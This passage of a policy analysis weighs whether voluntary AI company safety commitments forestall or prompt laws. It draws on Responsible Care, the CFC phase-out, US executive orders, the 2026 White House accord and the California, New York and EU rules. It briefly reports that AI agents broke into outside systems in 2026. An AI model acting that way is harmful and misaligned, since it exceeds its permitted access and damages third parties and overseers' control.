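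People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government authority. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. A preference this weak might be easy to change, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not test whether telling people about company promises would change it.

Surveys suggest that if voluntary promises weaken support for a law, they may do so more by making AI seem safer than by making companies seem trustworthy. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a link between trust in AI companies and support for strict regulation, but the link disappears after controlling for how dangerous people think AI is. Lundgren and Tallberg also controlled for perceived risk and found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation. An experiment could test this explanation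 by showing the Seoul commitments to half the participants and then asking everyone about a real bill.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried to win back public trust with a voluntary program called Responsible Care. In 1984, toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the program in October 1989 and required all its members to join. Lyon writes that one of its main aims was to prevent excessive government intervention, and quotes a former president of the association who called the program "the industry's franchise to operate".

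Like the Seoul commitments, Responsible Care left the most important choices to each company. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it contained more than 100 management practices but didn't require any level of performance. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying how large they should be, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so.

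King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions of certain chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies; 130 of these companies were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Without the adjustment for size, members would have looked dirty because they were large.

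Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members of the program. King and Lenox found no evidence that it helped members improve faster than other companies. In their main analysis, members improved more slowly. They treat this second result with caution because it was no longer significant when they allowed for lasting differences between companies. That method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

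The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Companies outside Responsible Care began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined. Members' emissions also fell, so looking at them alone would have suggested that the program was working.

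Responsible Care did not stop all new regulation, since Congress passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990. It could still have weakened or delayed other rules, which King and Lenox did not investigate. Their study is stronger evidence about what the public got in exchange for trusting the industry, and it found no visible environmental benefit from the program's members. If the program did prevent or delay any laws, the public was probably worse off.

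The industry later tightened the program. In 2002 it told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program, which outsiders would verify. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. Outside criticism evidently had some effect, but King and Lenox could make theirs only because federal law required the plants to report their emissions. They write that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

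### The shadow of hierarchy

The political scientists Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert argued in 2008 that industries regulate themselves effectively in the "shadow of hierarchy", when the government can impose a law and companies believe it will do so if self-regulation fails.

This belief affects how much the companies have to offer. The earlier example assumed that a campaign was certain to succeed. If it had only a 50% chance, the companies would have to offer 21 instead of 61, because an even chance of gaining the remaining 79 is worth 39.5, less than 40. If the chance were below 40%, they would not have to offer anything.

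King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies regulate themselves. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who considers the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backs the institute. The institute has twice passed its own assessment to the commission, which could then inspect for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. The SEC backs FINRA in much the same way, but Responsible Care had no comparable regulator to check and enforce its codes.

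Apart from the threat of punishment, the nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation had reduced the competition between them, so each had less to lose by spending money on safety. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that all the members of an industry are often harmed when it fails to regulate itself, which creates the collective action problem that Hay describes. That problem is easier to solve among a few companies that do not compete much.

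In a later summary of what makes self-regulation effective, King ranked outside pressure first, whether from the threat of government regulation or from independent organizations, followed by clear and impartial checks. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and Lenaerts, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of competing AI developers. In the model, voluntary commitments led to good results for society when they were binding and either other developers or an institution punished violators. The White House and Seoul commitments contain no such punishment.

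This thesis is in tension with forestalling. Companies make good promises because they fear a law, but a promise that satisfies the public makes a law less likely and so weakens the company's reason to keep it. Maxwell and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the public can return to politics whenever it wants. If rebuilding a campaign takes years, a promise may be strongest on the day the company makes it and get worse as the threat fades. A government can prevent this by retaining its power to act while the voluntary rules operate, as the nuclear regulator did.

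### When a promise led to a stricter law

DuPont's voluntary promise to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) helped to produce a binding rule. DuPont developed these chemicals in the 1930s, and they were used to cool refrigerators and propel aerosol sprays. From 1974 scientists found increasingly clear evidence that CFCs damage the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments agreed to halve production by 1999.

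After further scientific evidence appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to end its production by 1999. In June 1990 governments amended the treaty to phase out production worldwide by 2000. Many observers credited DuPont's promise with motivating the stricter rule. Governments may have been responding mainly to the same evidence, but DuPont had given them a reason to think the goal was affordable.

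DuPont also had a commercial reason. Its CFC patents had expired decades earlier and the chemicals brought in little profit, but it was well ahead in developing substitutes. A ban forced its competitors' customers to switch to products DuPont was well placed to sell. Lyon points out that a promise of this kind can persuade a government more effectively than lobbying, because a company that lied about the cost would hurt itself.

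The case fits one of the stopgap view's mechanisms, in which a company shows that a practice is feasible. But a binding treaty already existed when DuPont made its promise, so the promise strengthened existing law rather than leading to the first law. It also mattered that DuPont acted alone. Lyon thinks an industry that acts together usually wants to avoid regulation, while a single company that goes further than its competitors may want regulation to constrain them.

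Voluntary cuts can also give companies a reason to support a law. The aluminum producer Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level when it decided to testify in favor of mandatory limits. It wanted to be rewarded for those cuts under any law that handed out emission permits.

Voluntary programs that governments run have a different origin. Lyon observes that in the United States they tend to appear when there is no serious prospect of a law. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed taxes on energy, but it had abandoned them by June because of strong resistance. The climate plan it presented later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programs, which came too late to have caused the tax proposal to fail.

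Voluntary programs that governments offer after a bill fails can still do harm the next time. If an industry expects free advice and good publicity from such a program after a bill is defeated, it has more reason to fight the bill and less reason to regulate itself beforehand. The White House commitments on AI share features with both industry self-regulation and government programs, since the companies made the promises but the government arranged and announced them. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a law was within reach just because the government asked for promises.

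### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The evidence from other industries applies to AI only in part.

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Campaigning for a law is costly | Yes. The subject is technical, and the worst dangers threaten nearly everyone without giving any one group a special reason to organize |
| Most of the industry takes part in the promises | Largely. Most leading American developers signed the Seoul commitments, although their safety policies differ |
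| The public can tell what the promises are worth | Seldom. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had chosen to publish |
| Companies cannot easily withdraw what they offer | No. A developer can rewrite its safety policy, as several have |
| The public can campaign later if the promises fail | Yes for most harms, but possibly too late for a catastrophe |
| The companies are united in wanting to avoid a law | Not in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for one, while Meta opposes review before release |
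| Companies believe that a law will follow if they fail | It depends on the country and the year |

The model's first two conditions make it possible to forestall a law. The next three determine whether doing so would hurt the public, and AI falls well short of meeting them. So if AI promises did forestall a law, there is less reason to believe that the public benefited.

Lyon's point that citizens can campaign later is reasonable for pollution that continues for years, since people can measure it and demand stricter rules before most of the damage is done. It is less reassuring for a biological weapon made with a model's help, because the attack itself might be the first clear proof that the developer's safeguards were inadequate.

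AI companies disagree over regulation, which makes it harder for them to forestall a law, because legislators can cite a developer that says it could accept one. But that developer may not support every bill. DuPont stood to make money from the rule it encouraged, while an AI developer would lose money if a regulator stopped its most profitable model.

If companies' promises prevented or delayed a law on AI, the legislative record should contain signs of it. Support for a particular bill would weaken after the promises were made, and legislators or officials would cite them as a reason to wait. A bill that failed for other reasons, such as a change of government or a dispute over states' powers, would not be evidence of this effect.

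## Washington from 2023 to 2026: promises, bills and public attention

Leading American developers made promises to Joe Biden in 2023 and to Donald Trump in 2026, and Congress passed no law on frontier AI during that period. Biden wanted a law and Trump opposed one, so comparing the two episodes helps separate the effect of the promises from that of the president.

### Biden's order and its repeal

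Biden's order on safety test reports, Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, turned part of that year's promises into a legal duty. He did not need Congress because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. This fits the stopgap view, which predicts that companies first promise something and government then makes it compulsory.

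The duty lasted less than 15 months. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later, he told officials to end every measure the Biden administration had adopted to regulate advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Voluntary arrangements filled some of the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not make the testing transparent to the public or cover every frontier developer.

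Biden's order proved no more permanent than a company's safety policy, because a new president can revoke a predecessor's order on the first day. A statute would have been harder to undo. A bill on AI innovation and accountability by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar came closest to becoming one, but it did not advance after leaving committee in the last Congress.

The 2023 promises are hard to blame for the lack of a statute. The administration used its executive powers three months later, which it would not have done if it thought the promises had solved the problem. The promises may still have reassured individual legislators, but no bill came close enough to passing for anyone to measure a loss of support.

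### The fight over state laws

States began writing their own AI rules while Washington was repealing its own. The Trump administration and much of the industry responded by seeking federal preemption. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove its own version of the measure.

Trump tried another approach that December, issuing an executive order meant to counter state AI laws. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* lists it among several deregulatory steps. But a president cannot override a state statute by order alone. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a national policy framework for AI. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, the framework proposed overriding state AI laws without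 creating a new regulatory body.

The attempt to cancel state AI rules through federal law is the closest the federal government has come since 2023 to the transfer of decisions that critics describe. By 2026, some state legislatures had started to make these decisions, which they had not done in 2023. A federal law that cancelled their rules and put little in their place would therefore have returned the decisions to companies. That transfer would have come from Congress rather than from a voluntary commitment, and it had not happened by December 2026.

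### Executive Order 14409

The administration became more cautious in 2026, when new models could reportedly find and exploit software flaws faster than earlier models. Officials drafted an order asking developers to show the government such models before release. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

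Trump called off the signing ceremony at the last minute. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Several technology executives had reportedly objected, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* names David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, among the critics. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, allows up to 30 days for the review, compared with 90 in the earlier version. Companies fought over the review's length even though it was voluntary in both versions.

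The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The review works in four steps:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
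2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The definition depends only on cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, even though OpenAI and Anthropic treat biological weapons as one of the main dangers in their own policies.

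Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. WilmerHale notes that the government has no veto and that developers keep control of the release date. If the NSA found during the 30 days that a model could disable a power grid, officials could tell the developer and warn the power companies, but the order would give them no authority to stop the release. The Congressional Research Service adds that the review could miss dangers if major developers stay out, if the NSA defines covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short.

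Of the five decisions, the order gives the government a real part in testing models and judging their abilities, if the developer agrees. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable and whether to stop. The NSA's threshold identifies the models the government would like to see, but doesn't determine which are too dangerous to release.

The government's threshold is also less public than the companies'. Anyone can read OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability and argue that it is too lax, but only people with the right security clearance can do the same with the NSA's. The order moved some power toward government but made this decision less open to public debate, although critics of voluntary commitments tend to assume that decisions become more open when public officials make them.

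### A framework that only the companies saw

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. On August 4, they presented the resulting framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration said it would not publish the framework. Outsiders know about it mainly through people familiar with the talks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) collects their accounts.

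The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, although one person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then examine it in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees may have only limited access to it during the review. If their access is limited, the framework would affect how companies use unreleased models internally, which most earlier proposals did not cover.

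Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. That exempts Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's models, the Chinese models that worry Washington most. American companies that release open models disagreed about whether the exemption helps them. They avoid a regulatory hurdle, but customers may prefer models that seem to have the government's approval.

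People who otherwise disagree about AI policy objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, said that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, feared a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything Biden had imposed. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that people could see and question its work. Smaller developers worried that a few large companies were shaping rules for the whole market. The framework was still secret in October, when two Democratic senators asked the administration how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

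Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a company could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. But Trump's order calls only for the benchmarking process to be classified. It does not require secrecy about who reviews a model, what a developer must hand over or how the government picks the partners who get early access. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether Thierer or Americans for Responsible Innovation has the better case.

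### The Joint Commitment

Pressure for a law grew quickly in September 2026. AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI then warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human existence. On September 15, House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House.

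At the meeting on September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The title follows an order he signed that day, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the title means AI.

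The document opens by leaving responsibility with the companies. "Every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan with these main elements:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
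- oversight staff with enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems;
- assessments by outside evaluators;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews reports on how the controls are working.

The commitment contains no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

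On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The commitment's second element addresses this kind of failure. But if executives overrule their safety staff again, the public will learn of it only from the company, its evaluators or an insider.

Anthropic and Meta hold very different views on regulation, but both could sign because the text leaves open whether there should be a law. Its only statement on the subject is "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The 2023 commitments, by contrast, were to remain in force until regulation covered the same issues, which at least implied that regulation would come.

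The signatories left the White House with different ideas of what they had agreed to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start". Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball calls the pact a stopgap until federal legislation, but the president who arranged it opposed the legislation.

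People who favor private rule-making can more plausibly cite the Joint Commitment as an example of their approach, although no public agency supervises it and supporters of supervised self-regulation would require one.

### What the bills would require

Members of Congress had many alternatives to choose from. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most comprehensive bill on frontier AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

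| Proposal | What it would require | Progress by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models, within a wider package | Discussion draft; its sponsors moved the frontier rules into a separate bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Public safety policies, model cards, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size; federal preemption of state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced in the House; no floor vote |
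| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | An Energy Department program to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control | Introduced in the Senate; sponsors asked leaders for a vote |
| Warner bill | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards; access to new models at least 45 days before release; incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent threats to national security | One senator's objection blocked it on September 29 |
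| Lieu-Moran bill | A "kill switch" in powerful models; power for the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown | Introduced in the House; no floor vote |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The proposals differ most in which of the five decisions they would take from companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still write their own safety policies, but the bill would set uniform national standards for audits and for assessing catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The board proposed by Senator Mark Warner would set the standards itself and could enforce them. The proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel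 Moran would go furthest on the fourth decision by letting a federal department order a company to switch off a model. Trahan said her bill should "just be the start".

Disagreement over federal preemption, which would override state laws, makes federal AI safety bills harder to pass. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, insists that a federal law must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has made it unpopular with some AI safety advocates and Democrats. Even if most legislators want safety rules, a bill can stall because they disagree about what states should give up in return.

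### Whether the Joint Commitment weakened the push for a vote

Speaker Johnson's comments after the White House meeting support the view that company promises forestall legislation. Asked about legislation, he talked about a "statement of principles" from the industry, with its "robust internal controls", and promised that Congress would keep deliberating. He did not describe any law he would like to see. Such a response from an official with power over the agenda is one of the signs that the theory predicts. The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected.

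The House had planned a six-week recess lasting until after the election, so it was not going to vote on September 29 whatever the companies promised. On September 15, Johnson had already said that companies could "self-police" and did not need the government to slow them down. Trump called the danger a "hoax" that week, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee since the start of the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

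Four Republicans discussed AI legislation with or in front of reporters on both September 15 and September 29, so their positions before and after the accord can be roughly compared. Johnson opposed legislation both times. Senator Thom Tillis wanted the industry to work out its own rules first and thought Congress could then make some of them law, and he said much the same two weeks later. Cruz was working on a bill with Thune and Klobuchar on both dates. Josh Hawley wanted federal testing before the accord, and on the day of the signing he published an article calling for it to be mandatory. The sample is small, and all four had already taken a position. But if the accord had quickly reduced support for a law, one might expect at least one of them to have changed position.

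Cruz's objection is weaker evidence than it first appears. Any single senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so the objection does not show how a majority would have voted. The reasons Roll Call reports do not include the companies' promises. Cruz said Warner's bill gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that he would prefer a role for independent judges, and that Congress should not legislate hastily. The White House also released the accord's text later that day, after the Senate exchange.

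The companies do not fit the theory neatly either. In September, several of the best-known chief executives were asking for a law, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that their warnings met "political intransigence" in Washington. The accord was most immediately useful to the politicians who opposed a law, because they could point to it as some action after weeks of alarming news. It probably made waiting easier to defend, but they had decided to wait before it existed.

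Voluntary commitments could still forestall a law more slowly, if campaigners lost interest over the following months, but there was little sign of this in October. The Democratic senators' letter about the secret framework came a week after the signing, and an organization called Team Human began campaigning for an international agreement to slow AI down. The industry still acted as though a law was possible. Three days after the ceremony, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress under Democratic control.

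### Whether public debate shrank

The theory's second test is whether public debate was lost. Americans clearly argued about AI far more in 2026 than in 2023, so the amount of debate did not fall. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill early in September. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington.

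Opinion surveys don't suggest that promises had reassured the public. Americans still preferred government authority to company authority in Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey, and in September 2026 Roll Call described the public as increasingly skeptical of AI.

AI was also a newly prominent issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to the law firm's later review, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article in the publication Transformer. The article also described strong AI legislation as much more likely than before, though any bill would still need Trump's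 signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Few of these arguments were about what safety policies contain. A voter angry about electricity prices has not expressed a view on how capable a model must be at hacking before its developer stops work on it. Britain's traffic forecasts escaped public argument in much the same way. Anyone can look up the companies' thresholds, but the NSA's are classified, so even a determined critic could not make those an election issue.

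Unlike the immigration debate in Wood's example, the American debate over AI covered more than one option. Politicians and campaigners proposed leaving companies alone, testing models, making developers liable for harm, switching models off and slowing development worldwide. Politicians tried to narrow these options mainly by invoking competition with China. Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", and Cruz also described AI as a race with China. They may be right, but they spoke as if the race were unavoidable, even though the two governments could in principle negotiate about it.

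The promises probably deserve little credit for the extra debate. People paid attention mainly because AI agents had broken into real systems and insiders had spoken out. But the record does show that voluntary commitments didn't stop Americans from talking about AI. When AI executives signed the most widely publicized set of promises since 2023, calls for tighter guardrails were mounting, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

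### Governing without a statute

Trump's administration appears to be supervising AI companies, although his speeches suggest that the state has left them to run themselves. Its national security agencies set a secret threshold for frontier models and arranged to examine models before release. The administration went further with Anthropic's Fable 5, requiring the company to suspend access to a model already on the market. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

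Trump explained the reasoning behind this in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". At the signing, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which could act against a company that deceived the public about its promises.

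This partly fits Burnham's account, in which a government hands over a decision but keeps control of it. If a model causes a disaster, the president can point to the sentence that makes every company responsible for its own technology. Until then, officials can still pressure companies privately. But Burnham expects politicians to play down their part, and Trump did the opposite when he gathered the executives around a table and signed the document with them.

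Critics who say that companies now make public decisions are therefore right about who formally decides, but only partly right about who has power. Anthropic controlled the release of its models until the administration intervened. The administration's informal control is a poor substitute for law. A company cannot easily appeal against a telephone call, and a future president who cares less about safety can stop making the calls. Hawley said in September that he was glad the administration was doing some testing "informally", but that he wanted more process so that it would continue.

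Informal rules can also become binding in practice without a vote in Congress. Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, which makes the government an important customer. The law firm WilmerHale advises its clients that the order's voluntary terms may well end up in procurement standards and contracts. A developer that wanted to sell to the Pentagon might then have to accept a review that the order describes as voluntary, under thresholds that its other customers and voters are not allowed to see.

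## California, New York and the European Union: what became law and who decides now

Congress passed no law on frontier AI between 2023 and 2026, but California, New York and the European Union did. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later.

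Supporters of the stopgap view can cite all three laws, because each relies on the kind of safety policy that companies first wrote voluntarily. Critics can cite the same feature, because a law that requires a developer to follow its own policy may still let the developer decide what the policy allows.

### What the laws require

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must write, publish and follow a safety policy, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and handles the risks of models it uses only internally. With each new model, the developer must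 publish a summary of the catastrophic risks it assessed. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks or violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

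New York's law is now very similar to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that negotiators replaced much of the bill's text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. It is also setting up an office with rulemaking power in its Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

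The EU act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its developer must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

The act states those duties in only a few lines, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is optional, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

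### Whether the promises led to the laws

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came before SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code of Practice, so they could have influenced all three. Their clause on capability thresholds is a good test of that influence, because a drafter who had never seen a safety policy might not have thought to include such a clause.

| Text | What it requires on thresholds |
|---|---|
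| Seoul commitments | Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced |
| California's SB 53 | Each large developer describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Essentially the same as California |
| EU Code of Practice | Each signatory defines measurable tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable |

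In every text, the company sets the threshold. But California dropped the word "intolerable", which was in the commitments the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in Seoul. A developer in California must explain which dangerous capabilities it looks for and how, but does not have to name a level of risk at which it would refuse to release a model. The EU code is closer to the Seoul commitments, because signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

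California's legislators acknowledged that they were building on company practice. Their findings in SB 53 state that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A press release from the office of State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, says that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that officials can enforce.

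This is good evidence for two of the stopgap view's mechanisms. The promises showed legislators that the practice was feasible, and the uneven results gave them a reason to make it compulsory. Wiener had a tactical reason to emphasize the connection, since a bill looks less burdensome if it requires what companies already do. But the findings and the content of the act support his account.

SB 53 drew on other sources besides the promises. The legislature's findings also credit the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request. The law firm ZwillGen says SB 53 draws extensively on the report's recommendations. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. Three advocacy groups, Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill.

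The legislature also wrote its own definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as the risk of contributing, in a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's framework sets a higher threshold, harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a definition copied from it would have excluded an attack that killed 500 people.

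The EU began work on its AI Act before companies made their voluntary commitments, so those commitments did not prompt the law. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, before any company had a safety policy. That proposal mainly concerned particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Member states added general-purpose models to their negotiating position in late 2022. The European Parliament adopted its own rules for such models in June 2023, five weeks before the White House ceremony. EU governments gave the act their final approval on May 21, 2024, the same day that Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments.

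The EU nearly left these models out of the act's binding rules in favor of self-regulation. In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models, at first without penalties. The three governments worried about holding back European companies, and two promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, were based in France and Germany. Negotiators nevertheless agreed on binding duties the following month. The proposal is one of the clearer examples of governments offering self-regulation as an alternative to a particular law, although the argument concerned future codes more than the promises companies had already made in Washington.

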